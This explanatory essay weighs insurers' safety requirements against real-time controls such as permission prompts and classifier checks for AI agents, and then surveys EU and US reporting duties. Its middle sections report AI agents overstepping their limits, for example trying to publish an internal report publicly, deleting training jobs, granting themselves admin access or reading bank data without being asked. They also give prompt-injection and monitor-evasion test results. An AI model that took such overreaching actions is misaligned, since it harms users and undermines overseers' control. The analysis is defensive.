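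Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. Suppose a group of uninsured firms has 100 accidents a year. Insurance makes the firms less careful, which would raise the number to 120, but the insurer's inspections bring it down to 105. The inspections prevent 15 accidents, but the firms still have five more than they would without insurance. Trout counts insurance as a source of safety only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for the carelessness that insurance causes. This is a demanding test, and few studies have the data to apply it.

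*The Dark Side of Insurance* also raises the suspicion that insurers might preserve long-term risks because their business depends on those risks. Trout replies that most of what insurers do already aims to reduce risk.

### Drivers who let their insurer watch

The clearest measurements come from car insurance. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million drivers in 22 US states between 2012 and 2016. A large insurer invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speeding and harsh braking, and could beep when the driver did something that counted against them. Drivers who took part received a small discount immediately. Their driving then affected their price at renewal, when they saved another 7% on average.

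Monitored drivers made fewer claims, but careful drivers may also have been keener to take part. Jin and Vasserman therefore compared monitored and unmonitored drivers' claims after the monitoring device was removed. Monitored drivers' claims rose by 0.009 per driver over six months relative to those of unmonitored drivers. Greater care alone should not have produced this rise, so they concluded that monitoring had reduced claims by about 23%. These drivers had used the device for 142 days on average, and the estimated reduction for a full six months is 29.5%.

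Per 10,000 drivers, the monitored group made 140 fewer claims in the first six months than comparable unmonitored drivers. About 90 of those claims were avoided because monitoring led people to drive more safely. The other 50 or so reflect who chose to take part. An insurer that simply compared the two groups would overstate the effect of monitoring by more than half.

The method can also understate the effect. It measures only the improvement that disappeared once the device was removed, so any lasting improvement counts as self-selection. But the result applies only to volunteers, who may be better at changing their habits than drivers who refused. Jin and Vasserman also can't separate the effect of hoping for a discount from the effect of drivers knowing they are watched.

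Only 10–20% of new customers completed the monitoring programme. If 15% did and their claims fell by almost 30%, claims among all new customers would fall by only about 4%. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer disliked being monitored as much as losing $93, which helps explain the low take-up. Deployers who don't want to share their agents' telemetry could limit the benefit of insurer monitoring in the same way.

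The study shows that monitoring made insured drivers safer, but it can't show whether having insurance did, because all the drivers were insured. Trout cites earlier research by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. A 29.5% reduction in claims from monitoring would cancel out an increase of up to about 42% from moral hazard, but only among drivers who agree to be monitored.

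The study is better evidence for monitoring throughout a policy than for a single inspection, because much of the benefit ended when the monitoring did. But a driver who hears a beep can slow down at once, while an insurer's alert about an AI agent works only if someone at the deployer acts on it.

### What cyber loss ratios measure

Cyber insurance resembles AI insurance more closely, but the evidence is worse. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone) standard. Insurers probably encouraged its spread, but companies also had their own reasons to adopt it as attacks increased.

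Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) treat cyber insurance as a warning in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. One of their concerns is the use of lawyers to keep damaging findings secret, which reduces what a firm owes but not the harm it does. Trout calls this the most severe way for regulation by insurance to fail. He also cites Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, who studied how insurers use big data and AI in cybersecurity and concluded that the effect on insurers' behaviour was minimal and "largely symbolic".

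Insurers' financial results look better. The loss ratio is an insurer's claims costs divided by its premiums over a period. According to Trout, US cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% in 2017, lower than in previous years, even though two attacks that year, WannaCry and NotPetya, led to about $3 billion in insured losses. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the COVID-19 pandemic, because the sudden move to working from home created weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Insurers responded by raising premiums, and the ratio later returned to its earlier level.

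A low loss ratio shows that an insurer charged enough to cover its claims, but not that its customers became safer. If an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays out $60 million in claims, its ratio is 60%. Raising premiums to $150 million lowers the ratio to 40% without preventing any attacks. Excluding the most expensive attacks from coverage also lowers it, but those attacks still happen and the policyholder bears the cost. Trout uses loss ratios only to argue that insurers price cyber risk well, and he acknowledges that exclusions and low sublimits contributed to their profits.

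Differences between insurers' loss ratios don't show whether their checks made customers safer. Among insurers that write the largest and most complex cyber policies, only about 5% had loss ratios above 100% in 2015–2017. The others may have inspected their customers more carefully, but they may also have charged more, chosen safer customers or been lucky. For an insurer that collects $10 million in premiums and normally pays out $4 million, one extra claim of $7 million would raise the ratio from 40% to 110%. Jin and Vasserman separated safer behaviour from self-selection using the removal of the device from the car, but these figures allow no equivalent comparison.

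Better evidence would compare the security of insured firms with that of similar uninsured ones. *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), a dissertation, combines case studies with data on more than 5,600 breaches at healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2021, and concludes that insurance "can" improve safety. Abraham and Schwarcz could agree with that conclusion, since the dispute is over how often insurance improves safety.

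Deliberate attacks make the effect even harder to measure. When one company improves its security, attackers may move on to another, so fewer breaches among insured firms don't necessarily mean fewer breaches overall. A company known to have cover for ransom payments could also become a more attractive target. The same problem will affect insurance for AI agents wherever the danger comes from outsiders trying to trick the agents.

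### Claims files and new monitors in anaesthesia

One of the most encouraging examples is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists began studying insurers' files on closed malpractice cases in the 1980s to find out how patients had been harmed. One hospital might see a particular fatal mistake only once in many years, but files from many insurers could show it happening repeatedly. According to Trout and colleagues, the project turned this data into best practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply, and insurance became easier to get.

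During the same years, operating rooms gained better monitoring equipment. Pulse oximeters measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, and capnographs measure the carbon dioxide in each breath. Because both can warn an anaesthetist of a problem in time to correct it, deaths would probably have fallen even if no one had reviewed old claims.

The two explanations overlap, though. Claims files that showed patients dying from undetected breathing problems gave hospitals a reason to buy the monitors. To the extent that hospitals bought them for that reason, records of past harm led to a form of real-time control, as supporters of after-the-fact accountability would hope. It is hard to tell how many of the lives saved to credit to the project and how many to the equipment.

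Insurers mainly shared their files, and doctors did the analysis. The project is therefore better evidence for pooling claims data than for having insurers inspect their customers. Claims files also record only harmed patients whose cases became claims, not the operations that went well. They can therefore show what causes accidents but not how often accidents happen, a gap that matters for AI agents.

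### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Insurers inspect nuclear plants much more thoroughly than they inspect most businesses. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers, has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff. They visit plants regularly and give each a rating that can add a surcharge to its premium. According to Trout, this rating correlates with the federal regulator's reports and the industry's own safety index in the available data.

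The correlation is good evidence that ANI's engineers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. It doesn't show that their visits made any plant safer, because the ratings could be accurate even if nobody acted on them.

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. The inspection results affect premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' mutual insurer, and any savings from preventing losses go back to the operators. Trout notes that nearly all the best-known successes of regulation by insurance involve mutuals.

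Operators had other reasons to put pressure on each other after Three Mile Island. Another accident could have turned the public and politicians against every plant in the country. Federal regulators were also inspecting plants. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) describes a partnership between the government, private insurers and power companies, so it is hard to isolate what the insurers added.

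Counting accidents doesn't help much either, because they are rare. Suppose 100 reactors each have a one-in-10,000 chance of serious damage every year, and insurers' inspections halve it. The chance of 40 years without such an accident would be 67% without the inspections and 82% with them, so 40 accident-free years would be very weak evidence that the inspections worked.

In the studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews, cover for small, frequent pollution had at best a weak benefit and sometimes seemed to make firms' behaviour worse. But insurance appeared to reduce harm from large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. This fits his view that insurers make more effort when one accident could cost them a lot.

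### Which conditions AI agents meet

The successful cases had different advantages, and AI agents share few of them.

| Condition | Where it helped | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Anaesthetists could study claims from many insurers | Very little so far |
| Hazards an inspector can see | Engineers can visit a reactor; a device can record harsh braking | Partly; permissions and spending limits are easy to check, misread instructions are not |
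| Stable technology | An inspector's knowledge of a reactor stays useful for years | No; a model, tool or prompt can change during the policy |
| Few insurers | ANI has a monopoly on some of the cover that US plants must carry | A few specialists, but general insurers also carry much of the risk through older policies |

Shared data is probably the easiest of these conditions to create. Trout and colleagues propose an incident database that combines public reports with insurers' private data, similar to one that cyber insurers are building. But sharing can weaken insurers' incentive to collect data. In a simulation, Jin and Vasserman found that if the car insurer had to make its monitoring data public, it would offer smaller rewards for taking part. Fewer drivers would then accept monitoring, and consumers would be worse off overall. Insurers of AI agents could avoid some of this problem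 by sharing the cause of each incident while keeping customers' individual risk scores private.

Having few insurers can help because each keeps more of the benefit of the safety research it pays for. Trout cites studies in which monopoly insurers spent more on preventing losses. He also warns that the negligence rule could weaken this incentive, because courts often judge a firm against normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry may not want research that raises the normal standard, because every policyholder below the new standard could become liable. Such an insurer would help the worst firms catch up but might discourage the best ones from going further.

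The size of the policy may matter even more for ordinary deployers. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, while small policies usually come with standard terms and little individual help. By Trout's reasoning, an insurer would do little to make the agent safer for a customer as small as the retailer that lost $33,500 to wrong refunds. Automated checks could lead insurers to do more for small customers by making each inspection cheaper.

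Trout thinks insurance could improve safety most by covering the rare catastrophes that leading AI developers might cause. Insurers normally exclude such risks, and he thinks governments would have to require the cover. Until then, insurers have little reason to prevent losses they don't cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the present situation as "regulating by withdrawal". An exclusion may discourage a company from using an agent at all, but it provides no guidance on using one safely.

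### Evidence that would settle the matter

No insurer appears to have published incident rates for comparable AI agents with and without its safety requirements. AIUC's indices of incidents and usage cover the whole market, so they can't show whether insured deployers did better than others. Trout and colleagues want regulators to collect figures on AI policies, possibly including premiums and loss ratios. Those figures would show how the market is developing, but they would share the cyber figures' weakness as evidence on safety.

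An insurer that covered enough similar agents could properly test whether its checks make firms safer. It might require a randomly chosen half of its retail customers to compare every refund with the order record before payment, then count serious errors in both groups. The count should come from the retailers' records, because claims leave out losses below the deductible and anything the policy excludes.

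The test would need to be large. Suppose 5% of refund agents cause a serious incident each year, and the requirement reduces this to 3.5%, about the same proportional effect as monitoring had on drivers. The insurer would need about 2,800 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, so several insurers would probably have to pool their customers.

A cheaper method would compare customers whose policies renew at different times. If an insurer added the requirement to policies as they renewed, starting in January, customers renewing that month would have to meet it six months before those renewing in July. Researchers could compare the two groups during those months. A change to a widely used model would reach both groups at about the same time, so it would be less likely to explain a difference between them.

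Both methods compare insured firms with each other, so they could show whether a requirement works, but not whether insurance itself makes firms safer. To find that out, researchers would also need incident records from uninsured deployers. Even then, comparing firms that bought insurance with firms that didn't could mislead, because careful firms may be more likely to buy it. A law that made insurance compulsory for certain agents would allow a better comparison, if somebody started recording incidents before it took effect.

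## Whether real-time controls work, and what they cost

Real-time controls are easier to test than insurers' safety requirements, because researchers can put the same dangerous request to hundreds of people or programs and count how many let it through. They also have to count the safe actions that a control delays, because people tend to switch off a control that interrupts them too often.

### People approve almost everything

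Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them and only 3% of individual requests, which suggests they read the plans more carefully. Many users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and in Anthropic's February figures, experienced users worked without manual approval about twice as often as new ones.

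To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). They refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks Claude's actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

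Combining the testers with auto mode would have helped very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 if they had spotted auto mode's misses as often as they spotted dangerous commands in general. A person who approves every action is therefore a weak backup for software, at least when the person has already clicked through dozens of harmless requests.

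The testers worked in an environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, and Anthropic sells the software that did better. People guarding their own files might be more careful, but other research makes the general result believable. Practitioners may keep approving an agent's actions out of fatigue or pressure to deliver, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), so a long run of approvals is poor evidence that they trust it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed too little information to judge it. A few reports had both problems.

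Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system without checking it properly. Shi and DiFranzo cite experiments in which people accepted an AI's recommendation when checking it would have taken more effort than relying on it. Frequent approval requests repeatedly put people in that position.

### Showing reviewers more

Users make better approval decisions when they have better information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved both the tool and the recipient, so a short request that doesn't mention the invoice rows gives the user no reason to refuse.

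Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe, and varied what they could see.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
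| The same information, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Spelling out the consequence may reduce unsafe approvals further, but the estimated effect ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 more. Even the best version let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A person approving all of the retailer's refunds would have 18 seconds for each. The volunteers took about that long per request when given a short description, and they approved more than half of the unsafe requests that way. At 33 seconds per refund, the retailer would need two people on duty around the clock.

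In a separate test with one agent, Hossain and colleagues also let the software behind the last version block actions by itself. Unsafe effects fell from 43.3% of cases to 5.0%.

Detecting a bad action doesn't help if a person then approves it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 113 people without software jobs supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks; for example, it read bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. A second group used an AI model that handled eight actions automatically and referred the other ten to them, including all seven cases of overreach. They blocked only 53.9% of the overreach and approved the rest.

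Some of these approvals were harmless. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Excluding that call, the people who had to approve every action blocked 68% of the overreach. They also faced far more overreach than a typical user would, which probably kept them alert.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Harmful actions are usually rare, and this makes even an accurate check hard to use. Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful. A check catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 95 true alarms and

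999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false ones.

There are about 105 false alarms for every real one. A person who spent 33 seconds on each alarm would need 93 hours to review them all. The testers in Anthropic's study were catching only one dangerous command in 20 after far less reviewing than that.

The company could check only actions that are irreversible or expensive. Anthropic's classifier labelled 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, which would be 8,000 of the million. If these included 80 of the 100 harmful actions, the same check would raise 76 true alarms and 79 false ones, so about half the alarms would be real.

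Real error rates give similar results. Auto mode runs a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. With the second stage, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The table applies these rates to the same million actions.

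| Check | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, invented rates (95% caught, 1% false) | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Every action, fast filter only | 93 | 84,992 | 0.1% |
| Every action, both stages | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| Irreversible actions only, invented rates | 76 | 79 | 49% |
| Irreversible actions only, both stages | 66 | 32 | 68% |

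A narrower check catches fewer harmful actions, which is acceptable only if someone can notice and undo the rest in time. It also depends on how many of the harmful actions the check covers. If only 20 of the 100 harmful actions were irreversible, a check limited to irreversible actions that caught 95% of the harmful ones would stop 19 and leave 81. The retailer would gain even less from narrowing its checks by type of action, because its agent mostly sends out money.

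How much trouble a false alarm causes depends on what happens next. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job, so the 4,000 false alarms would mostly lead to retries. If a person instead spent 33 seconds reviewing each alarm, the reviews would take about 37 hours. At the retailer, a false alarm might also make a customer wait until Monday for money they are owed.

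Designers can make almost any check look good by reporting only one kind of error. In its strictest setting, the system in *Parallax* blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, a rate few businesses would tolerate. Its default setting blocked none. That is encouraging, but with only 50 actions tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%.

### Software checks in use

Auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

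Results also depend on the tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of harmful actions on tasks they had made deliberately ambiguous. They consider this workload too different from Anthropic's to contradict the company's figure.

Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims.

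Some evidence comes from ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose which mode to use, and those who approve actions manually may be doing riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the sessions.

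Some harmful actions look harmless until they run. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another, because each project has its own script for it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, a system that gives each command a trial run in a sealed environment. An AI model reads a report of what the command did, then either keeps the result or restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

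Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. On the first, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in at least 14.8% with the others. On the second, which hid the harm inside the programs that a command starts, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the others. Caper blocked only 1% of safe tasks that looked identical to the dangerous ones. Wu and colleagues built the second set themselves, and it suits a system that watches what programs do. But the low rate of false alarms is impressive because most checks that catch more harm also block more safe work.

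A trial run can't test a payment in the same way, because Caper can't restore anything outside the trial environment. Caper therefore disconnects the environment from the internet and reports any attempt to reach outside it. The retailer would need a simulated payment system to test refunds, including records of which customers were entitled to them.

### What AI companies disclose about their own agents

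Anthropic's employees use auto mode by default when working with Claude Code. The company has described three actions that the check blocked. In one, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, it was about to shut down processes and delete jobs, which would have interrupted AI training on hundreds of specialised processors. In the third, it needed read-only access to billing data but tried to grant full administrative control. Anthropic chose these examples, so they don't show how often the check succeeds.

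Auto mode can also stop an agent from trying indefinitely. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, it hands control back to the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the run.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar check called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

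That comparison shows little about auto mode, because even without it, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded. OpenAI's results are better evidence that checks work. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of the attacks on its model succeeded, and the check was associated with a reduction of about 69% in that rate. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

METR's tests showed gaps in both companies' internal monitoring. A control that performs well can also be missing from a system where it is needed. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's research systems lacked the safeguards used on its public ones.

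### What happened in the stock market

Stock markets have relied on machine-speed controls for longer than AI companies have. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A 2013 order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

Knight's technicians had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that the new instructions accidentally switched on. While processing 212 customer orders, that function sent millions of orders to the market because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough.

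Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made the problem worse, because those servers then ran the old function too.

Since 2011, a US rule had required automated controls on orders before they reached the market, and the SEC found that Knight's controls fell short of it. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions worth more than $6 billion. If those positions grew at a steady rate, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second.

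Supporters of pre-execution checks can point to that second, because no person could have reacted that quickly. But the case is also evidence that requiring a control is not enough. It is a problem for supporters of after-the-fact accountability too. Knight was losing its own money and needed a rescue from investors to survive, so it had a strong reason to prevent the error, yet it had not connected the limit.

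Circuit breakers act later and more broadly. They halt trading for everyone when prices fall by a set amount, which gives people time to work out what is happening. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The recovery began shortly after an automatic five-second pause in trading of one important futures contract. In March 2020, US shares fell far enough to trigger 15-minute halts on four days, and the fall did not reach the next threshold on any of them. Exchanges and other market participants who reviewed the halts concluded that they had worked as intended. However, the exchanges were partly judging their own system, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

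Circuit breakers worked much worse in China. On 4 January 2016, the country introduced a system that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early that day and again on 7 January, when the session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

One explanation is the magnet effect. When prices approach a threshold, investors rush to sell before a halt stops them, which pushes prices closer to the threshold. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so a market that reopened after the first halt was already close to the second. The US thresholds are at 7%, 13% and 20%. Chinese shares continued to fall later in January without the circuit breaker, so the circuit breaker can't have caused all of the selling.

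The people affected by AI agents might panic about a halt, even though the agents don't. If the retailer capped its total daily refunds and customers found out, they would have a reason to submit their requests early in the morning, which would make the cap take effect sooner. A limit on each customer would avoid this, because one person's request wouldn't use up another's allowance.

Deployers also have fewer ways to repair mistakes than stock exchanges do. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. They could do this because everyone traded under rules that allowed it. A retailer can't cancel a refund that a customer has already spent, so its limits need to take effect sooner.

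### Lost speed

Most approval is slow because it requires waiting for people. In auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Business customers who adopted auto mode also submit about 25% more code changes for review. However, they may have been more productive to begin with, and more changes don't necessarily mean better software.

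Software checks cause much shorter delays. Even Caper, with its trial runs, takes a median of only 3.2 seconds per decision, which the retailer would hardly notice. A trading firm might not be able to wait that long, but it could still use a simple limit like the one Knight failed to connect.

The better reply to the objection about speed is to reserve slow checks for actions that matter. The retailer could let its agent look up orders unchecked, use software to check ordinary refunds against the order record, and have a person review unusually large ones. It would lose little time as long as few refunds needed a person's review.

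### Watching workers and customers

A check needs information, and a company can use that information for other purposes. The retailer's check might read customers' messages and purchase histories. If staff approve large refunds, the system could also record how long each employee takes. Ranking employees by those times would encourage them to click faster, making the check less useful. Research that Shi and DiFranzo cite found that record-keeping for accountability can make people fear surveillance and resist the practice.

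After-the-fact accountability has the same problem, since courts, auditors and insurers all need records. A real-time check may need fewer records. It can compare a refund with an order and keep only its decision. When Wu and colleagues' system detects a password or key in a command's output, it records what kind of secret it is without copying it. In auto mode, one filter looks for hidden instructions in the files an agent opens, but the model that decides whether to block an action sees neither those files nor the agent's explanations. Anthropic designed it that way mainly for security, but it also shows that a check can decide on an action without seeing everything.

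But collecting less makes later investigations harder. If the retailer deletes the customer's message after each decision, nobody can establish whether the agent misread it. The retailer could keep the messages for a limited time and let only investigators open them. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving developers, auditors and affected people different views of the same record, so a customer who disputes a refund doesn't need access to the entire log.

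### One control that fails everywhere

When thousands of companies use the same check, they share its faults. In 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A shared check for AI agents could similarly block every refund at thousands of retailers, or let the same harmful action through unnoticed at all of them.

Separate checks wouldn't necessarily be safer. Most small firms can't build one as good as a large provider's, and people who approve actions by hand share weaknesses too, as the 1,053 testers showed. The provider can reduce the danger by sending each update to a small share of customers first. Deployers can also set a crude limit of their own, such as a maximum payout per hour, that keeps working if the shared check fails.

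Deployers also have to decide what agents should do when a check stops responding. Stopping the agents makes customers wait, but letting them continue means they act without the check and with nobody watching. The retailer could decide separately for each kind of action, letting the agent answer questions about orders during an outage but holding refunds until the check is working again.

### Less care from people who rely on the control

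Like insurance, a safety control can make firms less careful. A third group in Yan's experiment began by writing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule told the system to act without asking, ask first or never act. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

When the system asked, this group approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action from the start. The figures aren't fully comparable, because people who had written a "never" rule were no longer asked about the actions it blocked. But even counting those blocked actions, 60% of the overreach in this group went ahead. People may have relaxed because they had already set rules, but Yan didn't test this, and some participants joined the group after random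 assignment had ended. All three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

Companies can measure this loss of attention. The retailer could occasionally insert fake refund requests that should be rejected among those its staff review, as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands, and count how many they approve. Airports do something similar by showing security staff images of fake weapons in X-rayed bags. Staff would also be less surprised by a real bad request, because they would know to expect some. If they still approved most of the fakes, the retailer would know that it couldn't rely on their approval and should lower the amount its agent can pay out.

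## What the law requires before, during and after an agent acts

If the retailer's staff approved most of the fake refund requests, their review would be a weak safeguard, but the company probably wouldn't be breaking any law written for AI. Those laws apply mainly to sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to the companies that build the most capable models. Several of the legal duties closest to real-time control had not taken effect by December 2026.

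In the table, "high-risk" is the EU AI Act's term for AI systems used for certain listed purposes or in the safety parts of regulated products. "Frontier developers" are companies that train the largest AI models.

| Moment | Duty | Who must act | Date of effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it (AI Act, Article 14) | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Postponed |
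| Before | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk (California's SB 53) | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| During | Tell people they are dealing with AI (AI Act, Article 50) | Developers of systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| During | Record events automatically (AI Act, Article 12) | Developers of high-risk systems | As for Article 14 | Postponed |
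| During | Monitor the system and suspend it if it seems dangerous (AI Act, Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | As for Article 14 | Postponed |
| During | Collect data on performance after sale (AI Act, Article 72) | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper | Unclear, because the definition of high-risk is postponed |
| After | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days (AI Act, Article 73) | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper | Unclear, for the same reason |
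| After | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency (SB 53) | Frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| After | Report safety incidents within 72 hours (New York's RAISE Act) | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in force |
| After | Compensate people harmed by defective products (EU Product Liability Directive) | Manufacturers, including software makers | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Just starting to apply |

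### Logs, overseers and monitoring under the AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the preliminary view that the Act's existing definitions cover them. Other EU laws also apply, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection, cybersecurity and product liability among the overlapping duties.

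Suppose the retailer also buys an agent that screens job applicants. The Act lists hiring, but not refunds, as a high-risk use, so its strictest rules would apply only to the new agent. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's classification depends on the purpose its developer intended, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. The guidelines also assess a complex agentic system as a whole, so a developer probably couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the hiring agent into parts that each look harmless.

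Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace how a risk arose. The European Commission's published text of Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a lawsuit. The tribunal's order against Air Canada came 460 days after the airline's chatbot gave a wrong answer, and a company keeping logs for only the minimum period could have deleted them by then.

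Deployers must also assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it. The clerk who noticed the wrong refunds on Monday had no authority to cut off the agent, so overseeing the hiring agent in the same way would break this rule. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. Better evidence would include a named reviewer, the events that trigger an intervention, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

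If the retailer has reason to think the hiring agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must, as the deployer, tell the developer and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use of the agent. The Act sets no deadline in hours for the suspension.

Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. This monitoring resembles what some insurers want, but the data goes to the developer. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template, by 2 September 2027.

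### How quickly someone must report

Serious incidents under Article 73 include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The system can cause the harm directly or indirectly. If the hiring agent unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, that could count as a serious incident even if nobody was physically hurt.

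The developer must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between its system and the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or for a breach of EU law that affects people in several countries. A developer can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, much as Hugging Face did when it warned its customers.

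A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the developer immediately, then the authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes draft guidance under which the deployer takes over the developer's reporting duties if the developer doesn't answer within 24 hours. The authorities have seven days from notification to take appropriate measures. Under the normal 15-day reporting deadline, up to 22 days could pass between somebody becoming aware of the incident and the authorities acting.

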